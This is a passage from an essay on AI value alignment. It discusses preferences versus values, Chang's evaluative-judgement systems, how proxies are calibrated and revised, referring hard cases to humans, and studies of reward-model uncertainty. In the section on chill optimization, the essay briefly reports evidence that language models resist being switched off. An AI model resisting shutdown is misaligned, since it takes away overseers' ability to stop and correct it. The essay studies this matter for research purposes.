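More examples made almost no difference, and logically they shouldn't, because the value and the feature predict every choice in the first stage equally well. The score therefore measures which explanation the models were biased towards before they received any evidence. The researchers similarly say that the test measures the models' inductive biases.

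This also makes the low scores less serious than they look. Someone who has always chosen software that adapts to its users might well care more about adaptability than about past errors, so a prediction that follows the feature is not necessarily a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always reasonable. The low scores after explicit instructions are more worrying, because they occurred even though the instructions had removed the ambiguity about what the models should do.

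The benchmark doesn't establish that people would do better. Human participants predicted a user's choice correctly 91 per cent of the time when told which value the user preferred, but nobody gave them the main test, which required finding the value themselves. In the artificial choices, value and feature also coincide perfectly, which seldom happens in life. The models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But no model, however capable, could learn from the first-stage choices alone which explanation was true of this user. A model would need to see her choose between a family doctor who explains little and a specialist who explains a lot, or ask her why she made her earlier choices.

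### Preferences as the target

Much research on AI alignment uses preferences as a stand-in for values, not only as evidence of them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* audited 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 82 per cent used preferences this way, while only 9 per cent based values on principles instead. Seventy-nine per cent neither defined nor described values, and in 91 per cent the researchers did not say which group's values they meant.

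These figures probably overstate how far the whole field relies on preferences. The auditors started from four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and the papers that cited them, so their sample will contain a lot of work on learning from preferences. Some of the classifications were also uncertain. Pairs of auditors agreed 75 per cent of the time about whether a paper defined values, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, so the true reliability is hard to judge. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a separate review of 172 papers, supports the general finding. It reports that definitions of value alignment are diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

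A paper can leave values undefined without confusing them with preferences. The audit quotes one of its four starting papers, in which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI say that their method aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not with any broader notion of human values. That claim is modest and accurate, but someone who used the same method and claimed to have captured human values would be confusing the two.

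Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor target even when researchers measure them perfectly. In decision theory, a preference is just a ranking of two options, without the reasons for it. Suppose an assistant has been told only that its user prefers trains to planes. She now has to get to an island, either by plane or by a fast ferry that burns more fuel per passenger. If she avoids planes because she is afraid of flying, the assistant should book the ferry. If she avoids them because of the climate, it should probably book the flight. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the assistant also needs her reason.

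They also argue that evaluative concepts are more than observable features that a system could add up. To judge whether an act is helpful, for instance, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act helped her do it. This is a good objection to superficial proxies. But what someone was trying to do and whether she succeeded are non-normative facts, so their account of helpfulness seems to describe a complicated proxy rather than give a reason to think there isn't one.

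Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align AI systems with standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. This would give the designers of a medical system a reason to have it refuse a patient's request for unnecessary antibiotics. But people would still have to decide what a good assistant is, and they could agree on bad standards.

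Defenders of preferences can reply that these criticisms apply only to crude uses of them. They can count only the preferences people would have if they were informed and thinking clearly, exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, or look at which preferences people want to have. On the last approach, a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes would count as preferring to stop.

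Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, answer that each of these corrections relies on a value judgement from outside the theory, because someone has to decide how much information is enough and which conditions distort a choice. They think even asking about preferences requires a theory of value, because there are infinitely many comparisons to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, an interviewer has to know to ask about cases where telling the truth would be unkind.

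The second point shows less than they suggest. The interviewer has to guess what the person might value, but she can ask about integrity without believing that it is valuable. The first point is stronger. The smoker himself can say which of his desires he would rather not have, and it is a non-normative fact that he says so. But the designer still has to make the evaluative decision that the smoker's considered wish should count for more than his craving, though that decision is easy in his case.

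The best defence of relying on preferences seems to be that they are evidence of value. People usually know more about their own lives than anyone else does. A designer who ignores their preferences in favour of her own theory of value is likely to make worse mistakes, and she would be imposing her theory on people who reject it. This is a strong reason to consult preferences and to be slow to override them. It doesn't show that satisfying preferences is the ultimate goal, because the argument depends on how well preferences indicate something else, or on the further value of letting people run their own lives.

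Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value" instead. These would record how people rank something, why they care about it, and how it fits with their other values. For example, someone who puts her career before her relationships might be ambitious, or she might be giving in to pressure from her family. Her ranking would be the same in either case, but a thick model should distinguish the two. Edelman and colleagues also want these models to represent values that people hold as a group, and to apply what people have endorsed in one situation to new ones.

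Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. The model would limit what counts as a value, excluding things like addictions and passing fads, but leave open which values anyone should have. These limits are unlikely to be so neutral. A desire for status might be a real value or a response to social pressure, and classifying it as either would mean taking a side. They acknowledge that the approach is mostly theoretical and has few implementations, so it is too early to know whether it works better than asking people about their preferences and their reasons.

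### Judgements and their content

Chang proposes giving systems evaluative judgements as input. A hiring system would receive the committee's judgement that Bing is creative and fair-minded, whereas a conventional system might record only that the committee hired him. Such judgements make explicit the values that are often unclear from choices alone. The Deep Value Benchmark provides some support, because the models did well in a separate exercise in which the researchers told them which values the choices embodied. Much of their difficulty had been in working out what those values were.

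The earlier objection was that the system still receives only the non-normative fact that some people made a certain judgement. Chang could reply by separating this fact from the content of the judgement. "The committee judged that Bing is fair-minded" is about the committee and could be true even if Bing were a bully, in which case the content, "Bing is fair-minded", would be false. Similarly, an entry in a weather diary consists of ink, but a farmer who reads "minus four" learns about the frost. A system that used the content could infer that Bing would be a good person to settle a dispute, which doesn't follow merely from the fact that the committee made the judgement.

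People depend on this distinction too. When a new member of the committee asks a colleague about Bing, she hears only what he says. If he is right and she has reason to trust him, she can still learn that Bing is fair-minded. So if the objection showed that a machine could never learn anything evaluative from a judgement, it would seem to show the same about her.

Suppose an experienced interviewer judges that Bing is fair-minded, but she is mistaken because he is fair only to people he wants to impress. The content of her judgement is evaluative but false, so the system has not received an evaluative fact. Its input would have been the same if she had been right. Relying on the content of her judgement requires some reason to trust her, such as a record of how her previous judgements turned out, and someone has to judge that too.

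The content can still help the system find the mistake. If the interviewer explains that Bing is fair-minded because he gives junior colleagues credit for their work, the system can compare this with what the junior colleagues say. It could not do this if she had only given him eight out of ten for fairness. This method can find errors that conflict with other evidence or with the judges' other beliefs, but not a prejudice that everyone shares and that all their judgements fit. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider a general worry of this kind, that evolution may have shaped human values in ways that give us reason to doubt them.

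Chang's definition of alignment makes it harder to say whether such a system would have failed. In her draft, a system is aligned if it matches our best-considered judgements about what is good, fair and so on. If these are the judgements people would actually reach after careful thought, the target is a psychological fact, and a system could be perfectly aligned with a prejudice that people still held after such thought. If "best-considered" means that people have responded correctly to what is valuable, the definition excludes such prejudices, but nobody can identify the right judgements without making an evaluative judgement. Her claim that preferences must answer to values suggests that she needs the second reading.

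It is less obvious that a language model trained on evaluative text receives the content of judgements at all, since it is trained on strings of characters to predict what comes next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nevertheless think that language models appear to learn the roles that words play, such as which sentences follow from which, and so may approximate the meanings of many evaluative words. A model might learn that a cruel act is bad, that cruelty usually involves someone's suffering, and that a surgeon who causes pain is not normally cruel. If understanding a word is largely a matter of knowing such connections, a model that learns them has at least some grasp of what "cruel" means.

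Understanding a judgement is different from knowing whether it is true. A model trained on seventeenth-century pamphlets might understand "witches deserve to burn" well enough to predict what else the pamphleteers would say. Rejecting the claim would require reasons against it, such as other texts that condemn burning people or evidence that there are no witches. The model gets these from people too, and how often a claim appears in its training data doesn't show whether the claim is right.

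Language models also fit awkwardly into Chang's contrast between systems that process non-evaluative proxies and systems that process evaluative facts. A company can instruct a model in evaluative words, such as "be fair". But the signals that trained it were non-normative facts, such as which word came next in a text or which of two answers a rater preferred. The company could replace the raters' clicks with written judgements and reasons from a careful panel, but training would still reward the model for agreeing with the panel, whether or not the panel was right.

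## What a system would need to know

A system that knew the enormous disjunction matching each value would not need a panel's judgements. When Chang concedes in her draft that a future AI might keep track of these disjunctions, she assumes it would also know which circumstances it was in and which of them were relevant.

Storing such a disjunction may be the easy part. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no features describe each candidate and ten describe the firm. This gives about a million kinds of candidate, a trillion ways to pair them, and a thousand kinds of firm. A list of whether the first candidate in each pair was better, for each kind of firm, would have about 1.1 quadrillion entries. At one bit per entry, it would fit on eight 20-terabyte hard drives. Each additional candidate feature would quadruple its length, so a realistic list would soon be too large to store, and the machine would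 need a rule that generated the entries. Someone or something would still have to get the entries right, and more storage would not help.

### Five kinds of knowledge

Chang's concession covers several kinds of knowledge, and a system could have some without the others. Her draft contrasts hiring for a widget factory with hiring a philosophy professor, and the table applies each kind of knowledge to both cases.

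| What the system must know | At the factory | In the philosophy department | Is observation enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which profiles realise the value | Is a slow but careful worker a good hire? | Is one superb book better than ten competent articles? | No |
| Which circumstances obtain | Will the new worker be on the night shift? | Can anyone else teach logic? | Yes, in principle |
| Which circumstances matter | Should experience of night work count? | Should the candidate's field count? | Only in part |
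| How values combine there | Can speed make up for carelessness? | Can brilliant research make up for dull lectures? | No |
| When a case is unfamiliar | Has anyone like this worked here before? | Has anyone applied with software instead of articles? | Only in part |

Which circumstances hold is an ordinary non-normative question. Some of these facts are hidden, such as whether the department's only logician is planning to retire, but a system could infer them from other facts without judging anything to be good or bad.

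It is harder to know which circumstances matter. The factory can observe that people who have worked nights before are less likely to leave within a month, but not whether this should count for more than giving school leavers a first job.

Whether observation can establish which profiles are good depends on the system's aim. Chang distinguishes systems with purely non-normative aims, such as finding the more profitable of two business plans, from systems whose aims are at least partly evaluative. If the factory wanted only the people who would assemble the most widgets per hour, it could find them by counting widgets. But Chang thinks most systems have some evaluative aims, because their designers also want them to be safe and fair. The factory, for example, presumably also wants workers who won't injure others. The philosophy department's aim is even further from being purely non-normative,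 since counting a candidate's articles doesn't show whether they are good.

Knowing how values combine also requires evaluation. The department might overlook a brilliant researcher's dull lectures if it has other good teachers, but not if she would be teaching the first-year course alone. A system could observe who teaches that course, but it would need a judgement about how much that matters. If some candidates are on a par, the system would have to know that too.

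A system can detect, without making any value judgment, that an application is unlike all the earlier ones. But an application written in green ink is also unusual, and the department would not want the system to treat it like one from a philosopher whose main work is a program for checking proofs. To tell the two apart, the system has to know which differences matter.

Observing a committee's verdicts would help with all of this, but only if the system had some reason to trust the committee.

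### Whether testing a proxy is circular

The need for evaluative judgement leads to an objection to using proxies at all. Suppose the factory uses a dexterity test as a proxy for being a good assembler. The objection is that:

1. The factory should rely on the test only if it knows that people who do well on it are mostly good assemblers there.
2. To know this, it has to know which assemblers are good.
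3. If it already knows which assemblers are good, it doesn't need the test.

The last step does not follow. The factory may know which of its present workers are good and still need the test for applicants it has never seen work. Suppose a manager watches fifty workers for a year, judges each of them, and finds that the test results match her judgements of 45 of them. If those workers are typical, the results would probably match her judgements of between 79 and 96 per cent of future workers. The factory could then use the test on ten thousand applicants. So a few evaluative judgements can calibrate a large number of non-evaluative measurements.

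I think this is the right reply, but it has limits. If one applicant in a thousand has a feature that reverses the verdict, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of the fifty workers has it. The manager could look for such people, but only if she already suspected that the feature mattered. If the factory hires only people who do well on the test, it won't find out how well the others would have worked unless it hires a few of them too.

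Calibration is much harder for the philosophy department. If it makes one appointment every two years, it will need a century to collect fifty cases, and each may take ten years to judge. It could borrow other departments' judgements, but it would first have to decide whether those departments were looking for the same qualities.

Judges also disagree. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call undesirable variation in judgement "noise". Chang objects that some of this variation may occur because the options are on a par. If two professors rank the same two candidates differently, averaging their scores will reduce any noise, but it may also rank one candidate above the other when they are on a par. The department could ask each professor whether a slight improvement in either candidate would settle the matter. If both say no, that is some evidence of parity, although the professors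 may just be unsure.

Chang's own design needs calibration too. Her machines could ask reliable judges whether Arun is productive, but they could also infer it from non-evaluative evidence, such as his posts about how much he enjoys beating his targets and his colleagues' complaints that he never comes out with them. She argues that this inference does not rely on Values Proxy, because the posts only help to generate the evaluative fact, which the machine then uses to decide whom to hire.

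But if the posts are misleading, the machine will base its decision on a false claim about Arun. He might post about his targets only because his manager reads what he writes. So even if the proxy is moved to an earlier stage, someone still has to check how well such posts indicate productivity, and whether they do so at other firms.

The circularity objection has some force when circumstances change. Suppose the factory switches from making widgets for toys to making them for pacemakers. The manager's fifty judgements were about toy widgets, where speed mattered more than perfection. She may need only a few new judgements to recalibrate the test, but first she has to realise that the old ones no longer apply, and for that she has to know which changes matter.

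### Limiting what a proxy has to do

The simplest response is to use a proxy only in the type of situation where someone has tested it. The factory could use the dexterity test for toy widgets but not for other work. Chang accepts in her draft that designers might defend this "fragmented" version of Values Proxy, but says they would then have to change their systems to fit it. She also expects such systems to be less efficient than ones that process values directly, though she offers no measurements. The approach assumes that someone can tell when one type of situation ends and another begins.

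Chang would instead build many small models, each for situations in which the same values matter. A factory, a hospital, a bank and a university department would have different models, because a good hire is different in each. Cheng reports that Chang would divide the models by normative problem rather than by practical task, so one model could serve several tasks if the same values mattered in all of them. Chang thinks the boundaries will mostly be intuitive, especially to people who know the field, and that existing hiring systems can provide a first list of relevant considerations.

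This seems right about factories and philosophy departments, which are easy to tell apart. The boundaries within a department are less obvious. Hiring someone to give first-year lectures and hiring someone to lead a research project may be one normative problem or two. Small models also depend on their designers knowing in advance which values matter where. The designers therefore supply some of the required knowledge, which makes the machine's job easier but doesn't explain how they obtained it.

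It is also unclear whether the models have to be small. A large model that applied one set of criteria to factories and another to universities could give exactly the same answers as two small ones. In either case, something has to determine which criteria apply to a new application. The better argument for small models is that people can test them more thoroughly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* supports this by arguing that nobody can enumerate all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model. A model that only ranks applicants for one kind of job has far fewer of both.

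### Changing the proxy and stopping early

A third approach keeps pursuing proxies but changes them as their effects change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem predicts that pursuing a fixed proxy will drive the features it omits to their minimum, proposed one version. They define a feature's sensitivity as, roughly, the true value people would add by spending one more unit of resources on it. At each stage, the proxy tracks the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the other features stay constant.

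For example, suppose a philosophy department values papers, originality and teaching equally, and each further unit of any one takes twice as much time as the last. It has 4 units of papers, 3 of originality and 2 of teaching, for a total of 9. Extra time does the most good in teaching and the least in papers, so the department uses these two as its proxy and leaves the time spent on originality unchanged. Moving time from papers to teaching brings both to about 3.32 units and raises the total to 9.64. Extra time now does the most good in originality, so originality replaces one of the other two in the proxy. If the department keeps repeating this process, it approaches the best division, with about 3.22 units of each and a total of 9.67.

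Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method reaches the best feasible state if Compactness holds. Neth objects that it requires people to measure every feature and its contribution to true value, but that people usually adopt a proxy because they can't do this. They would also have to hold constant the features the proxy omits, some of which they may be unable to measure.

These are serious objections to the claim that the method guarantees the best state, but a rougher version needs less knowledge. The head of the department might be confident that another hour of teaching would do more good than another hour of writing, without knowing how much more. She could then shift a little time from writing to teaching and compare them again. But this comparison is still an evaluative judgement, and she would have to repeat it as the department changed.

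Neth also considers "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best available proxy and stopping when things get worse. Someone can then build a better proxy and start again. This only requires being able to tell whether true value is rising or falling. In the earlier example of happiness and beauty, an agent that started from (3, 3) and stopped at the first sign of decline would finish close to the best possible state. But if people took too long to notice the decline, the world would already be worse than at the start.

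Neth thinks such delays are a real problem. At the factory, hiring for speed might raise output within a week and cause wrist injuries two years later. True value can also fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy. If the department's reputation declines after it starts hiring prolific writers, the new staff may be the cause, or a rival may have hired its best teacher. With AI systems, stopping also depends on the system letting people switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

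Requiring only that a system's preferences be consistent might avoid the need for proxies, but it gives almost no guidance about what is valuable, because consistency presupposes almost nothing about value. In decision theory, preferences that satisfy certain axioms are equivalent to maximising some measure of value, which nobody needs to write down. Neth argues that a system could satisfy these axioms and still kill everyone.

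### Referring cases to people

The remaining response is to let the system decide ordinary cases and refer difficult ones to people. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang describes weapons that cannot fire until a person initiates them and systems whose decisions a person can cancel. These arrangements don't require the machine to recognise difficult cases, but a person has to watch everything it does. Referring just the difficult cases saves people work only if the machine identifies them correctly.

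Chang wants machines to refer hard choices, in which the options are on a par, to humans. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) doubts that current designs can recognise such choices, arguing that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options. Chang is trying to build a different kind of system, which could avoid this problem if the project succeeds.

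Chang admits that referral is slow and may make her systems too inefficient for some uses. She suggests that designers could let a machine skip hard choices that have little effect on the result. She also thinks that areas full of hard choices are unsuitable for automation. That may be true of foster care, but a factory manager with two thousand applicants will not want to discuss every pair.

A hard choice is different from an unfamiliar case. The committee may have seen dozens of candidates like Arun and Bing and still find it hard to choose between them. The first applicant with forged references is unfamiliar but easy to reject. A system therefore needs to recognize both hard choices and unfamiliar cases, and success at flagging close calls would not show that it can tell when it is outside the conditions in which its proxy worked.

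### Whether reward models recognise unfamiliar cases

Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots, provide some evidence about the second ability. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Its scores are a proxy for people's preferences, which are themselves often a proxy for quality.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of this kind on 6,766 pairs of answers that people had compared. For each new pair, the model predicts which answer is better and measures how far the pair lies from its training examples. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system refers the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a slower and more capable language model. It does not refer pairs merely because the answers seem close in quality, since a better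 judge may not help if people themselves disagree. Chang would want such a system to refer many of those close pairs.

The researchers used two standard tests, RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and RM-Bench (11,943 pairs). RM-Bench is designed so that differences in style can mislead a model about content. The table gives the share of pairs for which the system agreed with each test's answer key.

| Test | No referral | Unfamiliar pairs referred | Same number referred at random | All pairs referred |
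|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (42.5% referred) | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench (44.1% referred) | 68.0% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs only | 44.9% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 78.9% |

Referring unfamiliar pairs worked better than referring pairs at random, so the model had some ability to recognise where it was likely to be wrong. But on RM-Bench, random referral accounted for 9 of the 14 percentage points gained, because DeepSeek-R1 was a better judge. On the hard pairs, the original model was right less than half the time. Even after referral, the system scored well below DeepSeek-R1 alone, so it must have kept many pairs it should have referred.

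When Xu and colleagues used the system to train a chatbot, the benefits were small. On one test, the chatbot won 28.1 per cent of comparisons when the system referred no pairs, 29.8 per cent when it referred the most unfamiliar 18 per cent of pairs, and 28.5 per cent when it referred about as many at random.

Their result depends on one way of measuring unfamiliarity. *RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Some train several versions of a model and measure how much their scores differ, while others use the training data to estimate how far a single model's scores could be wrong. The researchers trained models on three collections of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Two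 of the methods required too much computation to test above 4 billion.

No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model often mattered more than the choice of method, and two of the methods did much better when they started from a model that had already learned from 26 million comparisons. Larger models improved less than one might expect on a score that penalises confident mistakes, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence, so the problem may not disappear as models grow.

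On average, though, the models' confidence was fairly accurate. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, on 80 per cent of the pairs to which it assigns a probability of 80 per cent. In the two model sizes the researchers examined closely, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was below ten percentage points for every method. But a small average gap can hide large errors on a few unusual pairs, the ones that matter most for referral. The researchers also did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better chatbots.

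Studies of related systems find similarly mixed results. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that models that score each step of a solution consistently overestimate the chance of success. Recalibrating them largely removed this bias, but several standard recalibration methods did poorly on competition problems unlike the training examples. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training language models to state how confident they are. This improved their calibration on unfamiliar subjects too, but their calibration errors there often remained large, and a model could still be highly confident in several answers that contradicted one another.

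Researchers can check the answers to mathematical problems, so they can find out when a model is overconfident about them. It would be much harder to find out whether a hiring system is overconfident about who would make a good philosopher. The systems in these studies are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may be better at recognising unfamiliar cases.

But even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity can use only the information the system receives. Suppose the widget factory's hiring system receives only applications, and the factory switches from toys to pacemakers without changing its job advertisement. The same kinds of people will apply with the same kinds of CV, so the system will classify them all as familiar and refer none to the manager.
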